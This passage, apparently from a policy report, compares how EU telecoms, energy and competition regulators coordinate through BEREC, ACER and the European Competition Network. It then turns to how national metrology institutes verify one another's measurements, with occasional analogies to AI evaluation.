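The Act would also give the Commission much of what it failed to get in 2007. The Commission could veto most remedies, but not access to ducts and unused fibre, or a new standard form of network access that it would define itself. Regulators would have to consider remedies in a fixed order, starting with the lightest, and could move to a heavier one only if the lighter ones were not enough.

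In the broadband example, the regulator could no longer go straight to the arrangement it thought best for its own market. It would first have to ask whether rules on transparency and equal treatment were enough, then whether access to ducts and unused fibre would be enough for rivals. Next, it would have to consider the EU's standard product. If it still preferred a local arrangement that rivals already used, it would have to show why the standard product was inadequate, and the Commission could veto its choice.

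BEREC calls this almost a "presumption against regulation". Its most specific complaint is about the test for a veto, in which the Commission would ask whether a remedy is compatible with EU law and in particular with the Act's objectives, which include competition, competitiveness, resilience and sustainability. These objectives can conflict. A strict remedy may help new competitors while reducing the incumbent's income for building networks, and the law does not specify how to weigh one against the other. BEREC argues that the Commission would simply replace the national regulator's balance with its own.

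This objection is strong, even though BEREC has an obvious interest in defending its members' powers. A veto can make decisions more uniform, and the termination charges show why the Commission wants something firmer than a recommendation. But if the criteria are loose, national regulators will struggle to predict what the Commission will accept, and companies will struggle to plan.

The proposed "single passport" raises the opposite problem, because it would leave more to a single national regulator. A company could notify one regulator and then operate in other EU countries. In an early assessment of the Act, BEREC (2026) warned that enforcement would be concentrated in the country where the company had notified, so companies might choose a lenient regulator. Securities regulators outside Malta had much the same worry about crypto licences issued there.

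### Where the law stands

Governments have so far been wary. The Council of the EU's *Digital Networks Act* (2026), a progress report dated 2 June, recorded broad support for the aims. It also recorded doubts about the passport, the number of details left to the Commission, and the centralisation of phone numbering, which several delegations thought unnecessary. National officials had not yet finished their first reading of the text. Szczepanski's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) reports that, at a meeting of telecoms ministers a week later, several governments criticised excessive centralisation and asked for more time.

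Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July, planned to make progress on the Act, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026). The Act is also a priority in a joint roadmap that the Parliament, Council and Commission agreed in April. The Council of the EU's *Steady progress on the 'One Europe, One Market' Roadmap* (2026) recorded in October that all three were still committed to delivering it on time.

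Michał Kobosko, the lead negotiator for the Parliament's industry committee, has written a draft report that has opened another dispute, over whether companies that send very large amounts of internet traffic should have to pay telecoms operators. Loi (2026) noted on 29 October, in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, a critical article on a technology industry group's website, that the draft was nearing the stage when committee members propose amendments. The Parliament and the Council still have to settle their positions and then agree on a common text. Until they do, the 2018 rules apply, and the Commission can recommend a different remedy but seldom impose one.

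## Energy regulators: an agency that decides when national regulators cannot

National energy regulators set the charges for using electricity and gas grids and police the wholesale markets, where producers and traders sell energy to suppliers. In 2009, EU governments turned down a central telecoms authority but accepted an agency for energy, the Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER). ACER can impose a common method when national regulators fail to agree on one, but it cannot punish a company for abusing the market.

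### From forums to an agency

In the late 1990s the Commission started two regular meetings, the Florence forum for electricity and the Madrid forum for gas. Governments, regulators, grid operators and energy companies met there to discuss how to open national markets to trade. According to *The Governance of Markets, Sustainability and Supply* (Eckert, 2016), the forums did not work as decision-making bodies, but they encouraged regulators and grid operators to organise themselves. The regulators formed the Council of European Energy Regulators.

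In 2003 the Commission gave the regulators an official advisory role as the European Regulators' Group for Electricity and Gas. Like telecoms regulators, they now had both their own association and a formal committee.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 713/2009* (2009) then created ACER. The agency opened in Ljubljana in 2011 and now has more than 100 staff. Eckert notes that it still relies heavily on the national regulators' people and resources.

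### Why neighbouring grids need one answer

When a power station in one country sells electricity to a buyer in another, the current spreads over all the lines that connect them, including lines in third countries. Every day, before the auction for the next day's electricity, grid operators therefore have to work out together how much trade their lines can carry.

Suppose traders want to send 1,000 megawatts from country A to country B, and 8% of any power sent from A to B passes over a line in country C. The line has room for another 40 megawatts, so A can send B only 500 megawatts. But A's grid operator uses a different model of the grid, in which only 4% passes through C, so it wants to allow the full 1,000.

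If the auction allows 1,000 megawatts and C's figure was right, 80 megawatts will flow over a line with room for only 40, unless the operator pays power stations to change their output. If the auction allows only 500 and A's figure was right, buyers in B will needlessly buy more expensive local electricity.

Two AI institutes can keep working after publishing different scores for the same model, but grid operators must agree on one capacity figure before they can run an auction, and someone loses money while they disagree. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, puts the benefits of linking national markets at billions of euros a year in its *Evaluation of the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators* (2026).

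### How a disagreement reaches ACER

ACER decides on the method for calculating the daily figures but does not calculate them itself. ACER's *Decision No 10/2026* (2026) describes the procedure. The companies that run the high-voltage grids in a region send a joint proposal to their national regulators, who have six months to agree on it unanimously. If the regulators fail, or if they jointly ask ACER to decide, ACER has a further six months to do so. The regulators can also ask ACER for more time, and one group requested another three months to settle a method for trading within the day.

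ACER can rewrite the proposal after consulting the grid operators. Its director then needs a favourable opinion from the Board of Regulators, where each national regulator has one vote and decisions require a two-thirds majority. One regulator can therefore block an agreement in its region but not ACER's later decision. ACER cannot impose a method that more than a third of the voting regulators oppose.

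Auditors found that national regulators at ESMA were reluctant to vote against one another. The problem is probably milder at ACER, because voting on a method does not require anyone to accuse a colleague of poor work. But outsiders cannot easily check this. Eurelectric has asked ACER to publish complete minutes and detailed votes from the board's discussions.

Companies and regulators that object to a decision have two months to go to ACER's Board of Appeal, which can confirm the decision or send it back. They can go to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, only after the Board has ruled, and after that to the Court of Justice on points of law.

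In the five steps described earlier, ACER is an agency that can make binding decisions.

### One method, from deadlock to court

The largest test of this procedure came from the Core region, a group of 13 countries from France to Romania that needed a common method for calculating how much electricity could cross the borders between them. ACER (2019) counted 16 grid operators and 19 borders. The dates below come from a consultation paper, ACER (2018), and from ACER's *Decision No 07/2026* (2026), which corrected the method at the end of the dispute.

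| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Grid operators send regulators their first proposal |
| March 2018 | Regulators request changes |
| June 2018 | Grid operators submit an amended proposal |
| August 2018 | Regulators tell ACER that they cannot agree |
| February 2019 | ACER adopts a method |
| July 2019 | The Board of Appeal dismisses the German regulator's appeal |
| September 2022 | The General Court annuls the Board of Appeal's decision |
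| July 2023 | The Board of Appeal confirms the method again |
| October 2025 | The General Court annuls part of the method |
| March 2026 | The Board of Appeal sends the case back to ACER |
| June 2026 | ACER deletes the unlawful requirements |

The main dispute in the later stages was about lines inside a country. Such a line can limit trade between other countries, like the line in country C. The method therefore counted an internal line if at least 5% of some cross-border exchange flowed over it. But ACER also required grid operators that wanted to count internal lines to assess what would happen if the threshold rose to 10% or more. They also had to show that counting each line was the most economically efficient way to deal with congestion on it, compared with alternatives such as building new lines and redrawing the zones within which electricity has a single price.

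These conditions would have made it harder for a country to protect a congested domestic line at the expense of its neighbours' trade. They were also politically sensitive in Germany, which is a single price zone although most of its wind power is in the north and much of its demand is in the south.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had also taken its own approach to call termination charges. MLex (2022) reported that the regulator first argued that ACER should have ruled only on the points on which the regulators disagreed, not on the whole proposal. The General Court (2022) annulled the decision of ACER's Board of Appeal but held that the regulator could not challenge ACER's original decision directly, so the method stayed in place. When the case returned to the Board of Appeal, the French and Belgian regulators intervened in support of ACER.

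The German government then joined its regulator in a second court case, and they won. *The General Court annuls a decision of ACER* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, explains that EU law had only one test for counting an internal line, whether cross-border exchanges significantly influenced it, and that ACER could not add others. The court also found that ACER's efficiency test was irrelevant in practice once grid operators had made at least 70% of capacity available for cross-border trade, as EU law requires. ACER could not justify the test by arguing that it knew of more efficient solutions than the ones lawmakers had chosen.

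ACER produced a method exactly six months after the regulators gave up, and most of it survived. Grid operators have used it for day-ahead trading since June 2022. But the unlawful conditions remained in the text for more than seven years, and none of the parties commented when ACER proposed to delete them.

Like the short-selling judgment on ESMA, this one depended on the text of the legislation, which already contained a test for internal lines. The General Court did not let ACER improve on that test.

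### What happened when only Slovakia objected

The national regulators have since approved several amendments to the Core method without ACER's help. In March 2026, however, they failed to agree on one of the ten changes in a package that the grid operators had proposed in November 2025.

The tenth concerned capacity that grid operators sell months or a year ahead. The existing rules required the day-ahead calculation to take these earlier sales into account, even where this distorted the estimate of what the grid could safely carry. The grid operators wanted to separate the long-term and day-ahead calculations, and every regulator except Slovakia's supported them. The Slovak regulator argued that the new method for calculating long-term capacity was not truly coordinated, and that countries should not have to share the resulting losses.

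The regulators referred the package to ACER on 30 March. ACER held working meetings and a hearing, the Board of Regulators gave a favourable opinion on 8 July, and ACER approved the package with its own amendments on 16 July, three and a half months after the referral. In a purely voluntary group, Slovakia could have held up the change indefinitely, or the others could have gone ahead without a country whose lines they needed.

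ACER's record in other disputes is uneven. When a line is overloaded, grid operators pay power stations to change their output, and they have to share the cost if the flow came from a neighbouring country. The Court of Justice of the EU reported in 2024 that the General Court had annulled ACER's method for sharing these costs. ACER had used one threshold for all borders, while the law required a separate analysis of each. The *Individual Decisions* list on ACER's website includes a new decision on cost sharing from July 2026.

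ACER also had to replace a method for long-term capacity after Poland's grid operator appealed, according to ACER's *Decision No 09/2026* (2026). In 2022 it lost a case about a gas link between Hungary and Austria, as Agence Europe's *EU General Court annuls ACER’s decision* reported. But the General Court rejected a challenge by Aquind, a company planning an electricity cable between France and the UK. MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER’s interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* (2025) reported that the company had appealed. Cases that reach the courts are usually the most disputed ones, so they are a poor guide to how often ACER gets the law wrong.

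### A wider mandate and late implementation

*Regulation (EU) 2019/942* (2019) replaced ACER's founding law. Methods that apply to the whole EU now go straight to ACER, while regional methods still go to the national regulators first. ACER also gained a larger role in supervising ENTSO-E, the European association of electricity grid operators.

Even a binding method may be applied late. ACER's monitoring in 2024 found "significant delays" in carrying out EU electricity market rules, according to Agence Europe's *ACER calls for effective implementation of European electricity market rules* (2026). The delays affected the balancing of supply and demand, grid operation and the calculation of future capacity. In March 2026 ACER recommended clearer deadlines and reporting duties. It also asked for a more effective way to deal with non-compliance by ENTSO-E and the regional centres that coordinate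 grid operators.

Eurelectric accepts that the rules need effective oversight but criticises some of ACER's deadlines. It says ACER's timetable for a new type of long-term auction left no time to solve a problem with the collateral that traders must provide. It also complains that ACER at first dismissed concerns that some borders would get little or no capacity, and took them into account only in a second version of the method. Eurelectric's members have an obvious interest in looser deadlines, but the second complaint suggests that a central body can miss a problem that people closer to the market have already noticed.

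### Investigations across borders, penalties at home

The EU regulation known as REMIT has banned insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy markets since 2011. National regulators enforce it, and penalties vary by country. *Prezzi dell'elettricità e fiducia nell'integrità del mercato* (Cambini and Lo Schiavo, 2026) describes a €5 million fine, the highest Italian law allowed, that Italy's regulator imposed on a leading operator in July 2026. The regulator had to prove only that the operator's conduct could produce artificial prices, not that the operator intended to manipulate the market.

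In Austria, the regulator alleges that a supplier exploited an emergency on the grid two years ago, costing the grid operator about €5 million. The grid had too much electricity, and only one supplier was left to help reduce it. Groll (2026) reports in *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* that the affair has had no consequences. The Austrian and Italian cases differ in their facts, so they do not show that Austria is more lenient.

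A questionnaire that an EU task force on gas markets sent to national authorities provides better evidence of uneven enforcement. ACER (2026) summarised the results at a June workshop. Some countries lacked powers such as on-site inspection, or had no proper rules on penalties. National regulators were also short of staff and expertise. Most countries did have arrangements for cooperating on cross-border investigations.

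In 2024 EU lawmakers gave ACER power to investigate such cases itself if they involve energy for delivery in at least two member states. ACER's *REMIT investigations* explains that the agency can demand information, inspect premises and take statements. It must first consult the national regulators concerned, who can object if they are investigating the same facts or have already done so. The power does not apply to conduct before the revised law took effect on 7 May 2024.

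If ACER finds a breach, it sends the national regulators a report and recommends measures. The regulators have three months to tell ACER which measures they consider necessary. When it announced the detailed rules of procedure in February 2026, ACER (2026) stressed that enforcement remained the national regulators' responsibility.

If a trader manipulated prices in three countries, ACER could use its new power to produce one account of the facts in place of three partial investigations. But the three national regulators would still decide what to do about it, and their powers and maximum fines differ. In the terms used for AI evaluations, the findings could be consistent while the judgements still varied.

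ACER planned to begin its investigations in the last quarter of 2026 and expects a report could take a few years. It does not appear to have announced an investigation by early December. Criminal penalties are national too. InfoEUROPA's *Sanciones abusos en los mercados mayoristas de la energía* (2026) lists a Commission report on their effectiveness, published in September.

### The dispute over ACER's next powers

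The Commission is now evaluating ACER, as the 2019 law requires. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to rethink energy market watchdog’s expanded powers* (2026) reported that the review would cover the agency's effectiveness, efficiency and organisation, and whether its mandate still suited its work. The Commission invited comments until 6 May and hired a contractor to conduct surveys and interviews. It planned to present the findings to the Parliament, the Council and the Board of Regulators in the last quarter of 2026.

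In August 2026, before the findings were available, Euractiv's *Bruxelles soutient le régulateur du réseau énergétique dans son bras de fer* reported that the Commission intended to propose changes to ACER's powers in late 2026 or early 2027. The changes might include letting ACER draw up a single plan for the European grid. Christof Lessenich, a senior Commission official, was about to become ACER's director, whereas earlier directors had come from national regulation.

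Euractiv expected Germany to lead the resistance. The four German grid operators told the Commission that ACER had overstepped its powers and should coordinate and monitor rather than take more decisions. Eurelectric supports a stronger role for ACER in some areas, such as investigating the causes of blackouts, but wants the agency to remain independent of EU policymakers. Having a director from the Commission may make that independence harder to demonstrate. Markus Pieper, a former German member of the European Parliament who is now an alternate member of ACER's administrative board, would welcome an agency more independent of national governments, but said it would be difficult to get the necessary laws past them.

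## Why three networks became EU bodies and the competition network did not

Competition authorities act against cartels, in which rivals secretly fix prices or share out customers, and against dominant companies that abuse their position. Since 2004 the EU's national competition authorities have worked with the Commission in the European Competition Network (ECN). Securities, telecoms and energy regulators had similar networks, but lawmakers replaced all three with EU bodies, although the telecoms body, BEREC, is not an agency. The ECN is still a network, probably mainly because the Commission already enforced competition law centrally. Scholars have offered several other explanations for how these networks developed.

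### A network with an enforcer inside it

From 1962 the Commission enforced EU competition law almost alone. Companies that wanted an exemption from the ban on anti-competitive agreements had to notify the Commission, which alone could grant one. Within five years it had received more than 30,000 notifications, far more than its officials could examine. Most concerned fairly harmless agreements, because companies in secret cartels did not report them. National authorities mainly applied their own countries' laws and had little contact with one another.

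Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification and made national authorities and courts apply the EU rules in full. It took effect on 1 May 2004, the day ten more countries joined the EU. Critics, especially in Germany, feared that so many authorities would apply the rules differently. The regulation has several safeguards against this:

- A national authority must tell the Commission when it starts investigating a case under EU rules.
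- At least 30 days before ordering a company to end an infringement, it must send the Commission a summary of the case and the planned decision.
- It may not contradict a decision the Commission has already made on the same conduct.
- If the Commission opens its own proceedings, national authorities lose the power to apply EU rules to that case. The Commission must first consult any authority already working on it.

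Authorities can also give each other evidence, including confidential documents.

The members divide up cases by a rule of thumb. If lift makers fix prices in Belgium and the Netherlands, the two national authorities can work in parallel, or one can act for both. If the cartel affects more than three countries, the Commission usually takes the case. National authorities made about 85% of the decisions under EU rules in the system's first dozen years. The Commission made 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

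The ECN does not fit neatly into the five steps described earlier. The network has no legal personality or budget and cannot bind its members, so it resembles a formal committee. But one of its members can investigate and fine companies anywhere in the EU, which is close to direct supervision.

### Four authorities and one booking website

The Commission seldom uses its power to take over cases. In 2009 it reported that national authorities had sent it more than 300 planned decisions, and that the need to keep the law consistent had not led it to take over any of these cases.

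The power may still influence national authorities. *Transnational Bureaucratic Politics*, a review of research on cross-border networks of officials, suggests that coordination is especially hard when it is purely voluntary and no higher authority can step in. A national authority that knows the Commission will read its draft has a reason to avoid eccentric interpretations. But the Commission tolerates some real disagreements, as a dispute about hotel prices showed.

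Booking.com's contracts used to forbid hotels from offering a room for less anywhere else. In April 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted identical promises from the company. Hotels could now charge less on rival platforms, but Booking.com could still stop them from advertising lower prices on their own websites. In December the German authority banned this remaining restriction, and Germany's highest civil court upheld the ban in 2021.

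All four authorities had applied the same EU rule to the same company and discussed the case in the network. The French, Italian and Swedish authorities thought the remaining restriction protected Booking.com from hotels that used its website as free advertising. The German authority thought this risk was small and the harm to competition greater. In the terms used for AI evaluations, this was mostly a difference of judgement. The Commission had helped coordinate the first three investigations, but it did not take over the German case.

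The difference lasted until 2024, when Booking.com became subject to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bans such clauses outright and that the Commission enforces itself. As with call termination charges, a central rule replaced the national decisions.

### Stronger national authorities

By the 2010s the authorities had the same rules but very unequal means of enforcing them. Some lacked staff or could not search effectively for digital evidence. In Germany, members of a sausage cartel escaped about €238 million in fines by reorganising their companies so that the firms that owed the money no longer existed.

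The ECN+ directive, adopted in December 2018, set minimum standards for national competition authorities. They must be free from government instructions in individual cases and have enough resources to do their work. They must be able to inspect business premises and, with a court's permission, private homes. The maximum fine must be at least 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and authorities can make a company's successors pay. An authority can also ask its counterpart in another country to collect a fine. Most governments missed the February 2021 deadline for putting these rules into national law.

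The directive also made leniency rules binding. Under leniency, the first cartel member to confess can escape a fine. The ECN had published a voluntary model programme in 2006, and many authorities had adapted their own programmes to it, so lawmakers had a tested text to work from.

This made the national authorities more alike and more powerful without creating a new central body. By contrast, ACER's new power to investigate market abuse left national differences in penalties largely in place.

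The next reform concerns an exception in Regulation 1/2003. National authorities cannot be stricter than EU law on agreements between companies, but countries may have stricter laws on what a single company does. ICLE, a think tank usually sceptical of far-reaching competition rules, gave Belgium and Germany as examples. Belgium forbids companies, even those that are not dominant in the market, to exploit a business partner's economic dependence. Germany has had special powers over the largest digital platforms since 2021. A practice that is lawful under EU rules can therefore be illegal in one of these countries.

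In a call for evidence in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) named this risk of fragmentation and its own procedures as the two main areas for revision. A Polish member of the European Parliament accused the Commission of planning to centralise decisions in Brussels. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, replied that it did not intend to eliminate national powers, Bonini (2026) reported in *Competition*. The Commission was considering whether to harmonise the rules on single companies further or to expand coordination within the ECN, neither of which involves an agency.

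The Commission had planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, and governments were expected to agree on it no earlier than 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. The Parliament has less influence here than in the other three sectors because the Council only has to consult it.

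### Broad tasks and few powers

Most explanations start with a practical problem. The EU was adopting more and more common rules, but the national regulators applying them differed in age, powers and staff. In *Network Governance and Multi-level Delegation*, Coen and Thatcher (2008) studied how this problem led to the creation of CESR, the committee of securities regulators, and the European Regulators Group (ERG) in telecoms. They chose these two because they considered them the strongest networks of their kind.

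During the 1990s some academics called for European regulators independent of both governments and the Commission. Governments did not want to pay for new bodies or lose control over matters such as the treatment of former state monopolies. Many established companies feared losing a regulator they knew. The Commission worried about its own powers, and the Meroni doctrine limited what it could delegate. A network was a compromise that everyone could accept.

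Coen and Thatcher analysed the result with principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a task to an agent and keeps some control in case the agent pursues its own aims. The networks were the agents, and the Commission and the national regulators were the principals. The principals gave the networks broad tasks but few means of carrying them out. CESR's secretariat began with eight people, and the ERG's apparently had three, all provided by the Commission. The ERG also needed the Commission's approval for its rules of procedure. Both networks had rivals, such as committees of government representatives that voted on the detailed rules.

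This explanation fits the early networks well, including the one in energy. It also fits the ECN, which has no powers of its own and works alongside a Commission that kept the strongest controls of all. But because it fits all four sectors at the start, it cannot explain why they later diverged. Coen and Thatcher acknowledged another limit, which is that a network may gain influence through expertise, reputation and trust as well as through formal powers.

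But the need for coordination was not equally urgent everywhere. The Commission proposed an energy agency in September 2007 and a telecoms authority two months later. In 2009, the same Parliament and largely the same governments considered both proposals and accepted only the energy agency.

The physical connection between electricity grids probably made a difference. In November 2006 a German grid operator switched off a line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass, and about 15 million households across Europe lost power. A high mobile charge in Bulgaria affects callers in other countries, but it does not interrupt their phone service.

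*Transnational Bureaucratic Politics* also discusses Kelemen and Tarrant's political explanation. They argue that governments prefer networks when a decision would create clear winners and losers among countries, because an agency might rule against them and a network leaves them more control. This could explain why governments refused a telecoms authority. It fits energy less well, because the later dispute over Germany's internal power lines showed how much countries could lose from an agency's decision.

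### Institutions that protect what they have

Thatcher (2011) argues in *The creation of European regulatory agencies and its limits* that the Commission defended its existing powers and accepted agencies when they extended its reach. National regulators defended their autonomy and resisted strong agencies. Where lawmakers did create agencies, they built them on existing networks.

Competition is the clearest example of the Commission's role in whether networks became EU bodies. The Commission had been investigating and fining companies for decades, so an independent agency would have taken over some of its most important work. In the 1990s, German officials campaigned for an independent European cartel office, partly because they thought politics influenced the Commission's decisions. The Commission rejected the idea in 1997, and nobody has seriously pursued it since. National authorities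 had little reason to revive it after 2004 because they had just gained powers under the new system.

In securities and energy, by contrast, the Commission did not supervise firms or set grid methods, so it had much less power to lose to an agency. In telecoms, its 2007 plan would have increased its power by giving it a veto over remedies and creating an authority to advise it on using that veto.

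The argument about national regulators fits less well. Telecoms regulators did resist. Energy regulators would have preferred a stronger version of their own network, but they accepted an agency in which they vote on the main decisions. Securities regulators hardly opposed ESMA. Those that expected to keep their powers could see the new agency as a source of staff and authority.

Thatcher's point about building on existing networks holds in all three sectors. The heads of the national regulators sit on the boards of ESMA and ACER, and they run BEREC. The telecoms regulators' informal group, the IRG, also survived two rounds of reform.

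A proposal from November 2026 would also move powers to the centre without an agency. The Commission wants to investigate large breaches of consumer law itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. At present it can help national authorities coordinate but cannot enforce these rules directly, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The Parliament and the Council have yet to discuss the plan. If they accept it, consumer protection will resemble competition enforcement more than securities supervision.

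### Telecoms regulators rewrite the plan

National regulators can influence a reform as well as object to it. Boeger and Corkin's second study of telecoms, *Institutional Path-dependencies in Europe's Networked Modes of Governance* (2017), investigated how the regulators influenced the negotiations that created BEREC. It compared documents with 44 interviews, 21 of them with officials from national regulators.

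The regulators did not agree at first. Italy's, for example, was not opposed in principle to an EU agency. But they settled early on a two-page common position that rejected a central authority and proposed to strengthen the network, with a small secretariat to support it. The regulators also proposed a "pause for reflection", during which the network would give its opinion, instead of a Commission veto over remedies. The final law contained much the same arrangement.

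They then promoted this position in several places. The ERG's chair appeared before the Parliament, and its project team followed the negotiations and suggested amendments. Some regulators lent staff to their ministries while their country held the Council presidency. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, disagreed with its government's support for the veto, so it worked through other regulators and members of the Parliament.

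Near the end of the negotiations, the Czech presidency suggested a larger agency as a concession to the Parliament. Regulators told Boeger and Corkin that a few of them had spent a weekend rewriting the presidency's text and that their ministries then presented the new version to the Council. Boeger and Corkin could not confirm this account from other sources.

The study provides good evidence that the regulators influenced the details. The evidence that they changed the outcome is weaker, because most governments already opposed a central authority for their own reasons. Nearly half of those interviewed also worked for the regulators, and people who took part in a successful campaign may exaggerate its importance. Boeger and Corkin say that they wanted to test whether their explanation was plausible, and that a single case cannot show how common such influence is.

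There are some signs of such lobbying elsewhere. FESCO, the securities regulators' group, recommended a more formal committee before CESR existed, so a network may also press for more structure. The ECN worked on leniency and national enforcement powers before the 2018 directive strengthened its members. The energy regulators argued for a better version of their own network but got an agency. Lobbying by a network seems to work best when enough governments already want something similar.

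### Did CESR become too independent?

Some scholars put more weight on the EU institutions' wish to regain control of CESR. They compared CESR with the ECN because the two networks looked alike early on. Both dealt with large private companies, were similarly formal and began within two years of each other, yet only CESR became an agency.

The researchers read annual reports and other official documents, some from the 1990s. Between November 2019 and January 2020 they also interviewed nine people who had worked in or with the two networks, whether at national authorities, the networks themselves or the Commission. Some interviewees said CESR had begun to act as a political player in its own right, and that EU institutions and some governments distrusted it. The financial crisis gave them a chance to replace it with an agency whose budget goes through the Commission and whose chair answers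 to the Parliament. The ECN had stayed close to the Commission, so there was no similar reason to change it.

Turning a network into an agency does not always make it more independent. ESMA gained powers that CESR never had, but it also has more obligations to the EU institutions. One interviewee thought it now worked more for those institutions than for the national regulators.

The evidence for the motive is weaker. Nine anonymous interviews held about a decade after the events cannot establish how much a wish for control mattered compared with the crisis. Several interviewees said that ESMA would not have existed by 2011 without the crisis. The de Larosière group also had a straightforward reason to recommend an authority, because CESR had been unable to align national responses.

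The two networks also differed in that the Commission had enforced competition law since the 1960s but had no comparable role in securities. This could explain the different outcomes even if CESR had been perfectly obedient. And because the ECN never tried to become more independent, the researchers could only infer how the EU institutions would probably have reacted.

Telecoms and energy offer little support for the idea that agencies are created mainly to restrain powerful networks. The Commission wanted to replace the ERG because its common positions were too vague and weak. The energy regulators' group was weaker still, and lawmakers turned it into ACER. The researchers do not claim that a wish for control is the only reason for creating agencies, and CESR may be the only one of these cases where it mattered much.

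### How far there has been a drift towards central agencies

Central powers have grown in all three sectors where lawmakers created EU bodies, and none of the three has returned to an informal group. To that extent there has been a drift toward central control, but it was never automatic and has not always led to an agency.

| | Securities | Telecoms | Energy | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
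| Main trigger | Financial crisis of 2008 | Commission's review of telecoms law | Weak cross-border trade and worries about supply | Too many notifications and the coming enlargement |
| Who pushed | De Larosière group, Commission, Parliament | Commission | Commission and Parliament | Commission |
| Who resisted | Few regulators; Britain sought limits | National regulators and most governments | Governments wary of a powerful agency | Critics of decentralisation, especially in Germany |
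| Powers gained at EU level | ESMA supervises some firms, drafts binding standards and can settle some disputes | Commission can delay a remedy while BEREC gives an opinion | ACER decides methods when regulators cannot agree and investigates cross-border abuse | No agency; Commission reads planned decisions and can take over cases |
| Powers still national | Supervision of most firms | Market analysis and most remedies | Grid charges and penalties for market abuse | Most investigations and fines |

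The table shows the triggers and resistance for the main reforms, those of 2009 and 2010 in the first three sectors and of 2003 in competition. The sides have been different in later disputes. For example, some securities regulators now ask ESMA to take over the supervision of crypto companies.

Competition enforcement, by contrast, became less centralised. In 2004 the Commission gave up its monopoly on exemptions and handed most cases to national authorities. It could do this because it kept the power to take cases back. The ECN is therefore poor evidence that a network of equals can manage without a central authority.

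The timing was also irregular. Securities regulators got an agency only after a crisis changed what governments would accept, and telecoms regulators have kept their network through two attempts to replace it. In each sector the Commission had to propose a change and win enough support from governments. The process involved so many refusals and compromises that "drift" is a misleading word for it.

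Four sectors are too few to show which cause matters most, and several causes usually acted together. In energy, the agency met an urgent practical need, and the regulators' network was also weak. In telecoms, the need was less pressing, and the regulators were well organised and had governments on their side. The most convincing explanation for the ECN is that the Commission already enforced competition law, so an agency would have duplicated or removed something that worked reasonably well.

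## How national measurement laboratories check that their results agree

National metrology institutes keep their countries' reference standards for quantities such as mass, voltage and time. Factories, hospitals and testing laboratories ultimately rely on these standards for their measurements. No institute can take over another's work the way the European Commission can in competition cases, but since 1999 the institutes have accepted one another's measurement certificates under a voluntary arrangement. They support this acceptance with interlaboratory comparisons, in which they regularly measure the same objects and publish how far apart their results are.

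### The 1999 arrangement

The main motive was trade. If a Mexican factory sells precision weights to a German drug company, the buyer wants to know that a gram measured in Mexico equals a gram measured in Germany, and would prefer not to pay a German laboratory to check. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM, 1999), the meeting of member states of the Metre Convention treaty, noted a growing need to demonstrate that measurements made in different countries were equivalent.

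Directors of institutes from 38 countries signed the arrangement in Paris on 14 October 1999. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises work under the convention, had drafted it. According to CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), the arrangement is not a treaty and creates no binding rights or obligations. An institute can leave with six months' notice, and its signature does not commit its country's regulators.

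### How an institute gets its measurements accepted

Expert committees choose a set of "key comparisons" that test the main techniques in each field. For each one, a pilot institute writes the protocol and organises the exchange of a travelling standard, an object such as a weight or a resistor. Every participant measures it and sends the pilot a result with an uncertainty and a breakdown of its sources. The pilot leaves out any result that lacks an uncertainty.

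The rules in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) make it hard for a laboratory to change its result after submitting it. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic without revealing the size or direction of the anomaly. If the laboratory finds no mistake, the result stands. The laboratory can withdraw it only if something outside its own work caused the anomaly, such as damage to the travelling standard.

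The protocol covers how to handle the object and report the result, but participants can measure the object using their own methods. In AI evaluation terms, the comparison tests whether results are consistent without requiring consistent methods.

The experts then calculate a reference value, often a weighted average of the results, and publish each institute's deviation from it. The institutes don't all have to measure the same object. Regional groups run their own comparisons, and a few institutes take part in both the regional and worldwide comparisons to link the two.

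Besides good results in comparisons, each institute needs a quality system, meaning procedures that keep its everyday work up to the same standard. An outside accreditation body may assess the system, or the institute can submit it to its regional group, which may send experts to visit. The institute then declares what it can measure for customers, and how accurately. After a further review, these capabilities go into a public database, and the other institutes recognise its certificates for measurements within those capabilities.

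In November 2026 the database covered 262 participating institutes, 26,448 capabilities and 2,076 comparisons, according to BIPM. Ten years earlier, CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) reported almost 1,400 comparisons.

If a new comparison contradicts a listed capability, the regional group has 90 days to present a plan to deal with the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months of the discovery, the group must ask for the entry to be greyed out in the database. An institute can also withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty. CESR's review panel likewise published how well securities regulators were following CESR's standards, but a metrology institute with a poor result can lose recognition for a service that its customers need.

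### The bureau in Sèvres

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in Sèvres, near Paris, keeps the database and runs some of the comparisons. It also calibrates standards for institutes that lack the most advanced equipment. In 2025, it calibrated 54 electrical resistance standards for 13 institutes. Its director chairs the joint committee that reviews the institutes' capabilities and decides by consensus.

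In the five steps described earlier, the bureau coordinates. It does not license laboratories or tell them how to measure. It also does not vouch for the uncertainties they declare, because each institute is solely responsible for its own measurements. Disagreements go to the expert committees and then, if necessary, to the CIPM. Unlike ACER, the bureau cannot impose a method when the members cannot agree.

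### Ten institutes and one kilogram

Until May 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept in Sèvres. The definition now uses the Planck constant, a fixed number from physics, so any institute with the right equipment can produce its own kilogram. Some institutes use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. Others calculate the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the atoms it contains.

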